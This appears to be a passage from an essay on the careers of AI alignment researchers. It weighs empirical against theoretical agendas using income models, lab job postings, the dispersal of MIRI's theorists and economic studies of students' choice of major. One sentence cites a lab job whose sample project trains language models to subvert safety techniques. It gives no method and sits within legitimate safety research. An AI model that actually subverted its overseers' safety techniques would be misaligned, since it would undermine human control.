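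In their model, a small financial advantage also changes few people's choice of career. If training raised expected pay by 10% in a tenth of careers, only 1.6% of the workers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere would switch into them. The fallback gap in the alignment example is about six times as large, and it applies to one of only two options.

If fallbacks and beliefs stay the same, theory's share among newcomers also stays the same, however strong the hedge is. Hedging lowers that share over time only if something in the gap changes, such as pay outside alignment or the chance of a lasting post. Suppose the empirical fallback rises from $150,000 to $250,000, while the theorist's stays at $90,000. With a standard deviation of 1, theory's share falls from 38% to 27%. The hedge accounts for that 11-point drop. It had already lowered theory's share by 12 points before the fallback rose,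 but that earlier effect isn't part of the shift.

### Why the hedge has no single share

Researchers might also lean toward experiments on the merits, which the model represents with a mean relative conviction of −0.5 instead of 0 and a standard deviation still at 1. Theory's share then has four possible values, depending on which of the two causes, if any, are present.

| | No average leaning | Average leaning of 0.5 toward experiments |
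|---|---|---|
| Equal fallbacks | 50% | 31% |
| Unequal fallbacks | 27% | 13% |

Together, belief and the hedge take theory from 50% to 13%, a drop of about 37 points. If the hedge is counted first, it accounts for 23 points, or 63% of the drop. If belief is counted first, the hedge accounts for the fall from 31% to 13%, which is about 18 points, or 48%. Either order is valid, so it can be correct to say that the hedge explains most of the drop or that it explains less than half.

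The order matters because both causes move some of the same people. A mild supporter of theory might leave it because of a slightly changed view or a slightly worse fallback, and the move is attributed to whichever cause is counted first. The order matters more when the belief is stronger. If the average leaning toward experiments were 2, the hedge would still remove 23 points when counted first, but less than 2 when counted second, because belief alone would already have left theory with about 2% of the field.

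Economists face the same problem. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, warns against adding explanations to a regression one at a time to measure each one's contribution, since the answer can depend on the order. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging a cause's contribution over every possible order. This method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and Shorrocks (2013) set it out as a general framework in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. In the example, the method attributes about 20 points to the hedge and about 16 to belief.

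The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it is a convention. With five causes (the hedge, belief, funding, available jobs and prior skills), it covers 120 orders and requires knowing theory's share for all 32 combinations of causes. It also doesn't measure the practical effect of making fallbacks equal while beliefs stay the same. In the example, theory's share would rise from 13% to 31%, and that 18-point rise is the hedge's contribution when counted second.

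Headcounts alone can't show whether people are hedging. A theory share of 27% could come from a fallback gap of 0.61 and no average leaning, or from an average leaning of 0.61 and no hedging. Evidence of hedging has to come from comparing people who differ in their fallbacks or in how much they need one.

### Who should hedge most

The table below changes one feature of the original example at a time, with mean conviction back at 0 and the standard deviation at 1.

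| Case | Gap | Theory's share |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.61 | 27% |
| $100,000 a year of other income, whatever happens | 0.37 | 36% |
| Engineer who would still earn $220,000 outside after doing theory | 0.08 | 47% |
| 80% chance of a lasting alignment post | 0.20 | 42% |
| 10% chance of a lasting alignment post | 0.92 | 18% |
| Engineer whose outside pay has sunk to $150,000 after ten years of theory | 0.31 | 38% |

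**Wealth.** Income from other sources, such as savings or a partner, cuts the total gap by about 40% and the pure insurance gap by three quarters, from 0.18 to 0.04, so richer researchers should be more willing to choose theory. Saks and Shore (2005), in *Risk and Career Choice*, derived a similar prediction for careers in general and found that wealthier American students tended to choose riskier ones, particularly business.

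Family background may matter in the same way. *Rich Grad, Poor Grad* (Leighton and Speer, 2023) found that students with more educated parents were less likely to choose safe subjects. Hegarty (2025) found that people whose parents had been laid off tended to work in less risky occupations. Parents pass on tastes and information as well as security, so a safety net is not necessarily the cause of either pattern.

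**Prior skills.** For an experienced machine-learning engineer whose old skills keep most of their value, the gap shrinks from 0.61 to 0.08.

A fallback job that is available whichever agenda someone chooses can even make theory more attractive. Suppose theory leads to an income of $200,000 or $40,000 with equal chances, while experiments lead to a certain $120,000. With log utility, the gamble on theory is worth a certain income of about $89,000, so someone who cares only about income chooses experiments. If they can always take a software job at $110,000, the worse outcome of theory rises from $40,000 to $110,000. The gamble is then worth about $148,000, so they choose theory.

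*Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves that this is general. When people gain a fallback they can take after seeing how a gamble turned out, they always become less risk-averse, even if the fallback's quality is uncertain. *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow* (2026) extends the result to people who find information costly to take in. Both proofs assume that the fallback's value is independent of the gamble's outcome. For alignment, it follows that good outside options favour experiments if only experiments keep those options open, and theory if the options stay open regardless.

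**Job security.** The gap is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it vanishes for someone sure of a lasting post. Most applicants to MATS get no offer, but prospects look much better for people who do get into a fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes, estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety. That figure is preliminary, and some of those jobs may not last. Still, hedging should be strongest among people trying to enter the field and should weaken once they have secure jobs. A researcher who chose experiments out of caution might then drift toward theory, unless they have come to prefer experiments.

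**Skill decay.** The engineer's freedom to try theory doesn't last forever. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) used online job advertisements to show that skill requirements change fastest in science and technology jobs. Graduates in applied subjects such as computer science have their largest earnings advantage when they start work, and it then shrinks quickly. An earlier version of the study, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), found that it fell by more than half in the first decade.

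The last row of the table uses that rate. An engineer starts with an outside option of $250,000, and ten years of theory remove half of its advantage over $90,000, measured in logarithms. This is only an analogy, because Deming and Noray followed graduates' earnings over their careers, not what happens to people who stop using their skills. If the analogy holds, a year or two of theory lowers an engineer's outside option only a little, but a decade lowers it a good deal, so machine-learning skills would not protect someone indefinitely after a move to theory.

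**Time to transformative AI.** Some researchers expect AI to replace most human labour within years. A fallback is worth less to them because they'd have less time to use it. Suppose a researcher spends three years trying to establish an alignment career, has a 60% chance of failing, and expects income to stop mattering once such AI arrives. If it arrives in thirty years, failure means 27 years in the fallback job, the gap averaged over the whole period is 0.55, and theory's share would be 29%. If it arrives in five years, failure means two years in that job, the gap is 0.25, and theory's share would be 40%.

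But the assumption that income will stop mattering may be wrong. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world where AI takes over all human work and households that are richer when it arrives control more of the AI labour. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more wealth controls 10% more AI labour. Households compete to be richer when AI arrives, which pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. A researcher who expects this has a reason to care more about money now. If it doubled the weight they put on income, the five-year gap would rise back to 0.49.

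Short timelines also affect *m*. Theory that needs decades to produce results looks less useful to someone who expects to have five years, which is roughly why MIRI's leaders stopped supporting their agent foundations team. So if people with short timelines avoid theory, that is poor evidence that they are hedging.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the researcher chooses only once and that a theorist whose career fails earns $90,000 permanently. These two simplifications matter more than most of the numbers above. In reality, the theorist could retrain. If they spent one year on $90,000 while learning to train models, then earned $250,000 for nine years, the average gap over the decade would be only 0.06, and 48% of the field would stay in theory. A good part of the case for a strong hedge therefore depends on how hard it is for a theorist to learn machine learning later.

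The other simplification works in the opposite direction. The formula counts the importance of the work in full even if the researcher soon has to leave it. If someone values the work only while they are doing it, *m* counts only with probability *p*. Theory's lead in importance then has to exceed 0.61/0.4, or about 1.53, and its share drops to 6%.

The model also places no limit on posts, so everyone can do the work they prefer. Suppose instead that funders will pay for twenty theorists and forty people want to be one. If ten of the forty choose experiments because the fallbacks are better, the remaining thirty can still fill all twenty posts. The hedge would then change who the theorists are, and perhaps how good they are, but not how many there are.

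Convictions are fixed in the model too. If a good fallback makes an agenda seem more important, part of the apparent effect of conviction comes from the hedge. The model also omits mentors' influence on newcomers, which could make a small initial effect grow over several cohorts.

Finally, the outside options in the model don't depend on why an alignment career fails. Suppose half of all failures happen during a general collapse in AI investment, when a machine-learning engineer can earn only $120,000 but the theorist can still earn $90,000. The gap then falls from 0.61 to 0.39, and theory's share rises from 27% to 35%.

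## Which alignment skills other employers pay for

The worked example gave the experimenter a fallback of $250,000 and the theorist one of $90,000. Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the experimenter's figure is too low for anyone a frontier lab would hire. The theorist's figure is harder to check because hardly any employers outside alignment advertise for work like agent foundations. A theorist who left would mostly be hired for mathematical ability.

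### What the labs want from experimenters

In its job listing *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI looks for someone who can turn a vague question about a model's behaviour into a hypothesis, build a way to test it, run the experiment and decide what the results support. Candidates need a PhD or equivalent research experience. They also need strong engineering skills in large-scale machine learning, for example with PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks. The base salary is $295,000 to $500,000, plus equity.

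OpenAI's capabilities teams want many of the same skills. The *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* job is for people who know reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), code well, and like simple experiments in tightly controlled settings. It pays $295,000 to $445,000, a lower maximum than the alignment post. *Researcher, Training* pays up to $600,000 but would be harder to get from an alignment job, because OpenAI wants people who have contributed to major training runs and know the latest ways to make large models efficient. That advertisement lists GPT-4o and o1-mini as examples of recent work, so its salary range may be out of date.

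The skills needed on two of Anthropic's teams overlap in a similar way. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role requires significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research and some familiarity with AI safety. One sample project is to train language models to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques and see how well they do. The *Research Engineer, Pre-training* role, on the team that builds the next generation of models, also involves Python, PyTorch and designing experiments, but its sample projects include spreading a training job over thousands of chips and keeping it running when some of them fail.

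Those two listings offered $315,000 to $340,000 and $340,000 to $425,000. The ranges were higher in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. The table compares them with pay at OpenAI and two nonprofits, METR and Resolution. METR tests models for dangerous abilities, and its figure comes from an older posting. Resolution is a new alignment organisation in Berkeley, and its figure for engineers comes from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*.

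| Employer and job | Main aim | Base pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, alignment | Safety | $295,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and reasoning | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, training | Capabilities | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Safety | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 |
| METR, research scientist | Safety | $158,000–$365,000 |
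| Resolution, research engineer in Berkeley | Safety | $236,000–$930,000 |

Within each lab, alignment and capabilities jobs have about the same minimum salary but different maximums. Minimum salaries vary more between employers. Anthropic's lowest alignment salary is more than twice METR's. Grants usually pay even less. The independent researcher who expected about $90,000 a year would have earned less than a third of OpenAI's minimum. The MATS stipend is equivalent to $83,000 to $100,000 a year, plus housing and food. Universities pay PhD students the least. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

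An experimenter at a small nonprofit could therefore get a large raise by joining a lab's alignment team. That is a good reason to learn machine learning, but it isn't a hedge, because the new job is still in alignment.

### How far the two kinds of job overlap

Some safety techniques have become ordinary commercial skills. *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, another job at Anthropic, involves refining the models the company sells. The work includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. The job has the same pay range as alignment science, and Anthropic conducts all interviews for both in Python. Another Anthropic listing offered $350,000 to $500,000 for someone to scale up reward models, which score a model's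 answers during this kind of training. Anyone who had spent two years on human feedback for safety reasons would have much of the background for either the post-training job or the reward-model job.

At OpenAI, a single team can work on both safety and capabilities, so a researcher could move from one to the other without changing teams or even projects. The job posting *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* is for a team that aims to build "safer, more capable base models", and OpenAI wants candidates who have developed or scaled the architectures of large models. The team in *Researcher, Alignment Science* publishes its research and also puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys.

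People can move in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* role pays $380,000 to $500,000 and requires no earlier work on safety, only strength in research engineering, machine-learning engineering or quantitative research. A safety team that will pay that much to someone new to safety is mainly paying for engineering and research skill, and outside employers have even less reason to pay for knowledge of alignment. So an empirical agenda is a good hedge to the extent that it involves training models and writing serious code. A year spent mostly prompting models and writing up the results would add less.

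METR judges candidates mainly by work tests and usually adds an in-person trial, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Someone who writes experimental code every week will be in practice for such a test, whatever the experiments were about.

### Where experimental skills fall short

MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and describes the results as impressions rather than statistics. It found two kinds of technical safety job at frontier labs. Researchers try out new ideas, while implementers build those ideas into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. A fellow with one good paper would struggle to get an implementer job, because the work needs senior software engineering skills, which usually take years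 in industry to develop, and the labs mostly fill these jobs from their own staff.

Interviewees also often found candidates weak at working in large production codebases. A research project can consist of a few hundred lines of code that nobody else reads. The best-paid capabilities jobs involve large shared codebases and require keeping thousands of chips in use, a skill few people can practise outside a big company.

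The skills that transfer best are general ones, such as training models, reinforcement learning, building evaluations and designing experiments. Outside safety teams, few employers would probably want knowledge specific to one safety agenda, such as how to build a control protocol. Interpretability is somewhere in between. Anthropic's sample projects for pre-training include making interactive visualizations of a model's internals, but demand for interpretability can fall even within safety. In 2025, the publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work.

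A salary range also says nothing about the chance of getting the job. To see how much this matters, take the earlier model with its standard deviation of 1, and suppose that anyone whose alignment career fails can earn $120,000, whichever agenda they chose. An experimenter also has a chance *q* of a $350,000 job at a lab. The gap between the agendas is then

0.6 × *q* × ln(350/120) ≈ 0.64*q*.

The share of the field that chooses theory is 26% if the lab job is certain, 37% if the chance of getting it is 50%, and 49% if the chance is 5%. At 5%, the hedge has almost no effect.

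The real odds are hard to find out, but Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* gives an idea of them for one specialised job. More than 1,000 people have completed Anthropic's take-home test for applicants to be performance engineers, who make its code run efficiently on AI chips. Dozens of them now work there, which is probably fewer than one in ten. But an experimenter can apply to many employers, and the alternative to a frontier lab may pay much more than $120,000. The job board that carried Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) had 89 research engineer jobs with disclosed salaries, which ranged from about $126,000 to $500,000, with a median of $300,000.

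People who already work at a lab may not have to apply for a new job if their team closes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred all seven members to other teams. The team's task was to promote the company's mission, so the transfers aren't evidence about experimental skills in particular. But a company of OpenAI's size has other work to offer when it closes a team, whereas MIRI had much less.

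### Where MIRI's theorists went

The closure of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on what theorists do when their jobs end. Three former members, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, have since joined the same new alignment organisation. Because all three stayed in alignment, their moves don't show that theorists can find work outside the field.

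When MIRI (2024) announced the split in its newsletter, one commenter asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat". Another, who was helping the theorists, described setting up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to apply for money on behalf of several of them. This first attempt to keep the group together brought in only fairly small sums, and it looked as though individuals would have to keep applying separately.

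While looking for work, Demski opened a Patreon account where readers could support the research directly. That August, Demski explained that several people inside and outside MIRI had said it seemed better to continue roughly the same research than to pivot. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski obtained grants and donations in 2025 to cover that year and the next, and had savings or other means to last beyond that. By January 2026, Demski was asking for money for 2027.

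That search ended with a job at Resolution. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* names five members: Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen. They intend to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team. McAleese counted only eight agent foundations FTEs worldwide for 2025, so a team of five is a large addition, even if some of them were working independently before.

Three people are not a fair sample of a team that McAleese estimated at ten full-time equivalents. People who stay in alignment announce their new jobs on its forums, and anyone who left for a bank or a software company would have less reason to. The three also had established reputations. Their experience suggests that such theorists can survive about two years without an institution, but a theorist with no publications might have had to give up.

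Resolution also raises what a theory job pays. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematical learning theory to alignment, founded it in 2026. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though without the equity that frontier labs can add. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries of $236,000 to $930,000 depending on level, with most strong researchers starting at $236,000 or $346,000. Engineers in Berkeley are on the same scale. If the agent foundations team is too, its members earn at least two and a half times what the independent researcher expected from grants.

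In the model's terms, this raises alignment pay for theorists and perhaps their chance of a lasting post, which makes theory more attractive without improving the fallback. Newcomers have the most reason to hedge but gain the least for now. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but doesn't currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers later.

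Resolution's security depends on Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder, and $52 million of the $160 million is conditional on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided most people's funding during the earlier shortage.

### Mathematicians and their other employers

Employers outside alignment may still want theorists for the mathematical ability they had before they worked on agents. Theory groups select for this ability. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science are probably suited to theoretical alignment. It also reports that ARC was open to people with no research background and looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge and serious thought about alignment. Iliad runs a month-long alignment course for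 people with strong mathematics and, according to Udell, chooses applicants by their estimated mathematical strength.

Quantitative trading firms hire mathematicians for their grasp of probability and their speed at solving problems. They have little reason to care whether a candidate spent three years on idealised agents or on number theory. People in formal verification use computers to prove that a program does what its designers intended, and groups that build AI for mathematics need people who can judge a machine's proofs. Both jobs use skills close to a theorist's, although someone who had only written proofs on paper would first have to learn a proof-checking language.

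These are plausible fallbacks, but none of the three theorists traced above took one. The fallbacks also don't come from work on agent foundations. A mathematician who could join a trading firm before starting on alignment theory can probably still do so a year or two later, so the agenda has barely changed the fallback. However, the theorist misses the improvement in the fallback that two years of experiments would have brought.

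Long periods of theoretical work may do more harm to job prospects, especially if the work stays secret. Demski was tired of the highly secretive research at MIRI and wanted to publish more, perhaps in academic papers. Hiring committees can't read secret work, which is a particular problem for university jobs, where publications count for a great deal. Demski has since published papers through the ILIAD conferences on alignment theory, but a mathematics department might not give those papers much weight. Experimenters at labs also face restrictions on publishing, but companies can test how well they code.

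Pure theorists can't easily fall back on university posts in AI. At Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence advertised for a research scientist to develop decision-making models with strong theoretical foundations and test them rigorously in experiments. Outside universities, Simplex's *Research Scientist* post is for people who do rigorous mathematics and also work with real models and data. The nonprofit FAR.AI welcomes new alignment ideas and experience of leading machine-learning research in candidates for its *Research Scientist* post. A theorist who can also run experiments has all three options, so spending a few months learning to run them might be more useful than proving another theorem.

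Some people have moved between theory and well-paid or powerful jobs elsewhere. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as MIRI noted in 2024. Jacob Hilton went from reinforcement learning at OpenAI to running ARC. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, so neither career shows what pure theory alone is worth on the job market. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, though tenure is about the safest alternative a mathematician can have and is very hard to get back.

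### What governance theory is worth to a government

Governments are hiring, but many of the jobs may not suit a governance theorist. The UK AI Security Institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Many of those posts are technical, and growth on that scale also requires people who can run an organisation. CAIF's first chief executive came from the institute, where they had worked on strategy and delivery across policy, research and operations.

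The employers MATS Research interviewed wanted policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make rules. People learn much of this only on the job. MATS Research therefore recommends placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which it considers far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. It held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this evidence is thinner.

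These interviews suggest that the governance theorist's score of 8.3 at a government agency in the earlier illustration was too high. The theorist's writing skill will still be useful, since policy staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters in memos and briefings. Some theorists can also get practice without changing jobs. For example, MIRI's Technical Governance Team commented on draft documents from NIST, the US standards agency, and on a proposal by four senators.

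Among a governance theorist's other fallbacks, law firms pay well but require a law degree. Think tanks are probably the closest match to governance work, though many depend on donors, and some share donors with alignment research. Policy teams at frontier labs would value knowledge of AI, but they also need people who can deal with regulators. The civil service generally pays far less than labs pay engineers, so even a governance theorist who finds a good match in government will rarely earn what an experimenter could.

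Grantmaking pays better. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* job pays $220,000 to $300,000, but the ideal candidate has a technical background or has negotiated deals for computing power. The foundation wants its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* to have at least three years in AI safety, preferably including hands-on research on model safety or evaluations. So people who have run experiments have an advantage even in a job that consists mostly of reading, judging and writing.

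80,000 Hours points out that technical researchers may be able to move into governance, where few people have technical training or know the industry. Governance theorists can't move into technical research as easily. Some governance jobs are therefore fallbacks for experimenters, and possibly for alignment theorists who understand current models.

### What automation does to the hedge

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, which seems to weaken a hedge that consists largely of knowing how to code. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* reports that Anthropic revised its performance engineering test three times. Earlier models did better than more than half of applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants within the two-hour limit. The new version uses unusual constraints borrowed from programming puzzles.

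Beginners face the greatest risk, because the organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they can tell when generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Most of the technical organisations also expected that within two years they would put a higher value on people who create new lines of research, as AI takes over more routine experiments. These are employers' forecasts, and MATS Research hadn't formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved.

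Pay shows no sign of a collapse so far. Between the older listing and the one from March 2026, the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment science rose by 11% and the top by 47%. In pretraining, the bottom rose by 3% and the top doubled. The job board listed 400 open roles at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Tools that make senior people more productive could have caused the larger increases at the top, but so could competition between labs or a decision to advertise several levels of seniority together. Advertised ranges also don't show how many juniors the company hired.

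Mathematics is undergoing the same change. AI recently refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Resolution's founders regard as a sign that automated alignment research may now be possible. They think theory could gain more than experiments, because even an imperfect proof is a good way to tell real progress from apparent. But they think models still lack the judgement to decide which theorems are worth proving, and suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Agent foundations consists largely of looking for good definitions. If the founders are right, the agenda trains an ability that AI will be slow to replace, while AI lowers the price of a more marketable one, proving theorems to order. Gillen is less confident, and joined partly to find out how much AI can speed up the research.

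With log utility, automation affects the choice of agenda only if it reduces one fallback by a larger proportion than the other, because the gap depends only on the ratio between the two. If AI halved both the experimenter's $250,000 and the theorist's $90,000, the gap would still be 0.61. If it halved only the experimenter's, the gap would shrink to 0.20 and theory's share would rise from 27% to 42%. If it halved only the theorist's, the gap would grow to 1.03 and theory's share would fall to 15%.

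Nobody yet knows which of these is closest, and it may differ between people. Experienced engineers' fallback options seem to be improving, but they had those options before choosing an agenda. A newcomer who learns to run standard experiments in 2026 might need a fallback in 2029, and employers expect to want fewer people with only those skills by then. The hedge may therefore be losing most of its value for newcomers, who have the strongest reason to want it.

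The table lists each agenda's main outside options. Jobs at Resolution and on the labs' alignment teams are missing because they are alignment jobs.

| Agenda | Outside options | Pay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical alignment | Capabilities work and post-training at frontier labs | $295,000–$850,000 | Strong on pay and shared skills, weak on the chance of getting in |
| Empirical alignment | Research engineering at AI companies more widely | $126,000–$500,000, median $300,000 | Moderate: 89 salaries on one job board, some of them possibly for safety jobs |
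| Agent foundations | Quantitative finance, formal verification and AI for mathematics | Varies widely; often high in finance | Weak: these employers want mathematicians, but none of the three MIRI theorists went to one |
| Agent foundations | University posts | Well below the labs | Moderate on pay, weak on openings |
| Governance theory | Government, AI safety institutes and think tanks | Usually well below the labs | Moderate on the need for government experience, weak on pay |
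| Governance theory | Law firms and lab policy teams | Often high | Weak: law needs a separate qualification |
| Any, but experimenters have an advantage | Grantmaking | $220,000–$300,000 | Moderate: two postings from one foundation |

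## Evidence from students and scientists in other fields

An experimenter who leaves alignment can usually earn much more than a theorist who does. Economists have studied whether pay gaps like this change what people specialise in, mostly by looking at college students and occasionally at scientists. Their work bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that people choose fields where they expect to earn more, that they accept lower pay for a safer income, and that researchers change topic because of jobs outside research.

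Economists have good evidence that expected pay affects which field people choose, though usually much less than their taste for the subject does. The evidence that people choose a field for career safety is only indirect. Hardly anyone has tested whether outside job options change what researchers study, which is the claim closest to the alignment case.

### How far students follow pay

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, surveyed 488 undergraduates at New York University. The students estimated what they would earn with a degree in each of several groups of subjects, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then saw what American workers earned, including graduates in each field, and answered the questions about themselves again a few minutes later. Many had been badly wrong about workers' earnings. For example, they had overestimated the pay of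 women with business or economics degrees by an average of 31%.

Before they saw the figures, students who expected 1% more pay in a field, relative to the humanities, put their odds of choosing it about 1.6% higher. But students also tend to expect good pay in subjects they like, so comparing students doesn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of taste. Wiswall and Zafar therefore looked at how each student's answers changed after seeing the figures. On this measure, a 1% rise in expected pay raised the odds by only 0.15%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. When they left out cases where students revised their expected pay by more than $50,000, the estimate rose to 0.275% and was statistically distinguishable from zero.

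The difference between these estimates matters for the worked model. Theory's share of the field in that model was 27% with a fallback of $250,000 after experiments and $90,000 after theory, compared with 50% if the fallbacks were equal. The table applies each of the students' response rates to the same gap.

| How Wiswall and Zafar estimated the response | Rise in odds from 1% more pay | Theory's share in the alignment example |
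|---|---|---|
| Comparing different students | 1.6% | 27% |
| Changes within each student, large revisions left out | 0.275% | 46% |
| Changes within each student, everyone | 0.15% | 48% |

The model's 27% therefore depends on researchers responding to money about as strongly as the students appeared to before Wiswall and Zafar separated the effect of pay from that of taste. If researchers respond only as strongly as the students did after that separation, the hedge would move very few people. Barth and colleagues' estimates of how much career fit varies lie between these extremes, and they left theory with 28% or 45%.

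The lower figures may be too low for newcomers to alignment. Many of the students had already studied a subject for a year or more, and switching would have taken extra time. Among first- and second-year students, the response was nearly twice as large as in the full sample. However, the students reported only their chances of graduating in a field, which are easier to revise than an actual choice of degree, although a smaller follow-up survey in 2012 suggested that the changes lasted. The answers were also imprecise. At first, 54% of the students put their chance of graduating in engineering or computer science at exactly 0% or 100%. Fewer did so the second time, and a move from 0% to 2% changes the odds enormously even if it has little to do with pay.

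Wiswall and Zafar also built a fuller model that included expected earnings over a whole career, ability, working hours and marriage. Expected earnings raised the average odds of choosing business or economics over the humanities from 1 to just 1.04. Taste explained most of the students' choices, though "taste" means everything the model couldn't otherwise explain, including the difficulty of switching majors.

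In alignment, the nearest equivalent of taste is the conviction that one agenda matters more than another. A newcomer may care a great deal about alignment but have no firm view on which agenda will help most, so a better fallback could easily sway their choice, even if they care little about money in general.

Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, studied students' actual choices rather than their stated chances of making them. Finance was one of the most popular careers for graduates of elite American universities until the crisis of 2008–09 eliminated many finance jobs. Shu compared MIT students who were at different stages of their degrees when the crisis hit. Those in their first year were 3.6 percentage points less likely to major in management or economics than the class of 2008, and 3.0 points more likely to major in science or engineering.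 Students in their second or third year didn't noticeably change their majors.

A rise of three points is small for science and engineering, which already had about 88% of students, but management and economics had only about 12%, so they lost nearly a third of their majors. Theory is the small field in alignment, so a response too weak to notice among experimenters could still be serious for theory. Three per cent of the 126 people who received MATS offers in summer 2026, for example, is about four people, half as many as McAleese counted in agent foundations worldwide.

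The crisis is a poor test of why the students moved. Finance jobs became both scarcer and riskier, and Shu notes that public anger may have made them seem less worthwhile. The recession also made students in every subject worry about finding work. The first-year students could have been following expected pay, seeking safety or reacting to what they now thought of bankers. They were also a single cohort, though Shu found no sign that MIT had drastically changed its admissions policy.

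Like Wiswall and Zafar, Shu finds that people respond most before they have committed themselves. Many newcomers to alignment have already spent years on machine learning or mathematics. High pay in the technology industry may have influenced their choice of degree, well before they considered alignment. That would bring more experimenters into the field even if nobody chose an alignment agenda as a hedge.

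Some MIT students responded to the crisis by working harder. Science and engineering majors who were in their first year at the time ended up with higher grade-point averages than earlier cohorts, by 0.19 at the 10th percentile but only 0.03 at the 80th. Similarly, a theorist worried about their career could learn to train models in the evenings. This would improve their fallback options without changing their agenda, so counting the researchers on each agenda would not detect it.

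### What the best mathematicians do

Quantitative finance is one of the most plausible fallbacks for a theorist, but Shu found that MIT's strongest science and engineering students were the least likely to enter finance. Students with a grade-point average one standard deviation higher were 44% less likely to take a first job in finance, and the pattern held for both investment banking and quantitative jobs such as trading.

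To see whether this was specific to MIT, Shu traced the careers of 462 people who had finished in the top 100 of the Putnam Competition, an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. About 10% of those who graduated between 2006 and 2008 took a first job in finance, less than half the share among MIT's mathematics majors. The five highest scorers each year were less likely than the other top scorers to have ever worked in finance, including as interns, and more likely to start a doctorate right after college.

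The subjects of this study are probably the most similar of any here to people who do agent foundations. The results suggest that the best mathematicians often pass up well-paid work that uses their talent, and so might also pass up experimental work. But a mathematics doctorate leads to a recognised profession, and the Putnam winners may have turned down finance partly because academia offered a reasonably secure alternative. A theorist living on grants doesn't have that security. Shu also couldn't tell whether the best students avoided finance out of taste or because it rewards other skills more.

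The students whom the crisis moved into science and engineering also had below-average academic records, scoring about a third of a standard deviation below their cohort's mean on MIT's admission index. If alignment works the same way, a better fallback will mostly attract people who were unlikely to become leading theorists. But an admission score is a weak guide to who could become one, since agent foundations depends heavily on philosophical judgement.

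### Whether people pay for safety

Higher average pay attracts even people who don't mind risk, so none of this shows that people want insurance. The test is how people respond to uncertainty about pay when the average stays the same.

Wiswall and Zafar asked students how likely they were to earn more than $35,000 and more than $85,000 in each field, to measure how uncertain they were about their pay. They estimated a risk aversion of 4.96, compared with 1 for the log utility in the worked model. For someone this cautious, the model's even chance of earning $200,000 or $40,000 is worth a certain income of only about $48,000, compared with $89,000 under log utility. When Wiswall and Zafar instead assumed that students were indifferent to risk, the estimated response to expected pay became several times larger. Students expected business and engineering to pay best but also thought their pay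 in those fields was more uncertain, and a model that ignores this uncertainty gets the effect of pay wrong.

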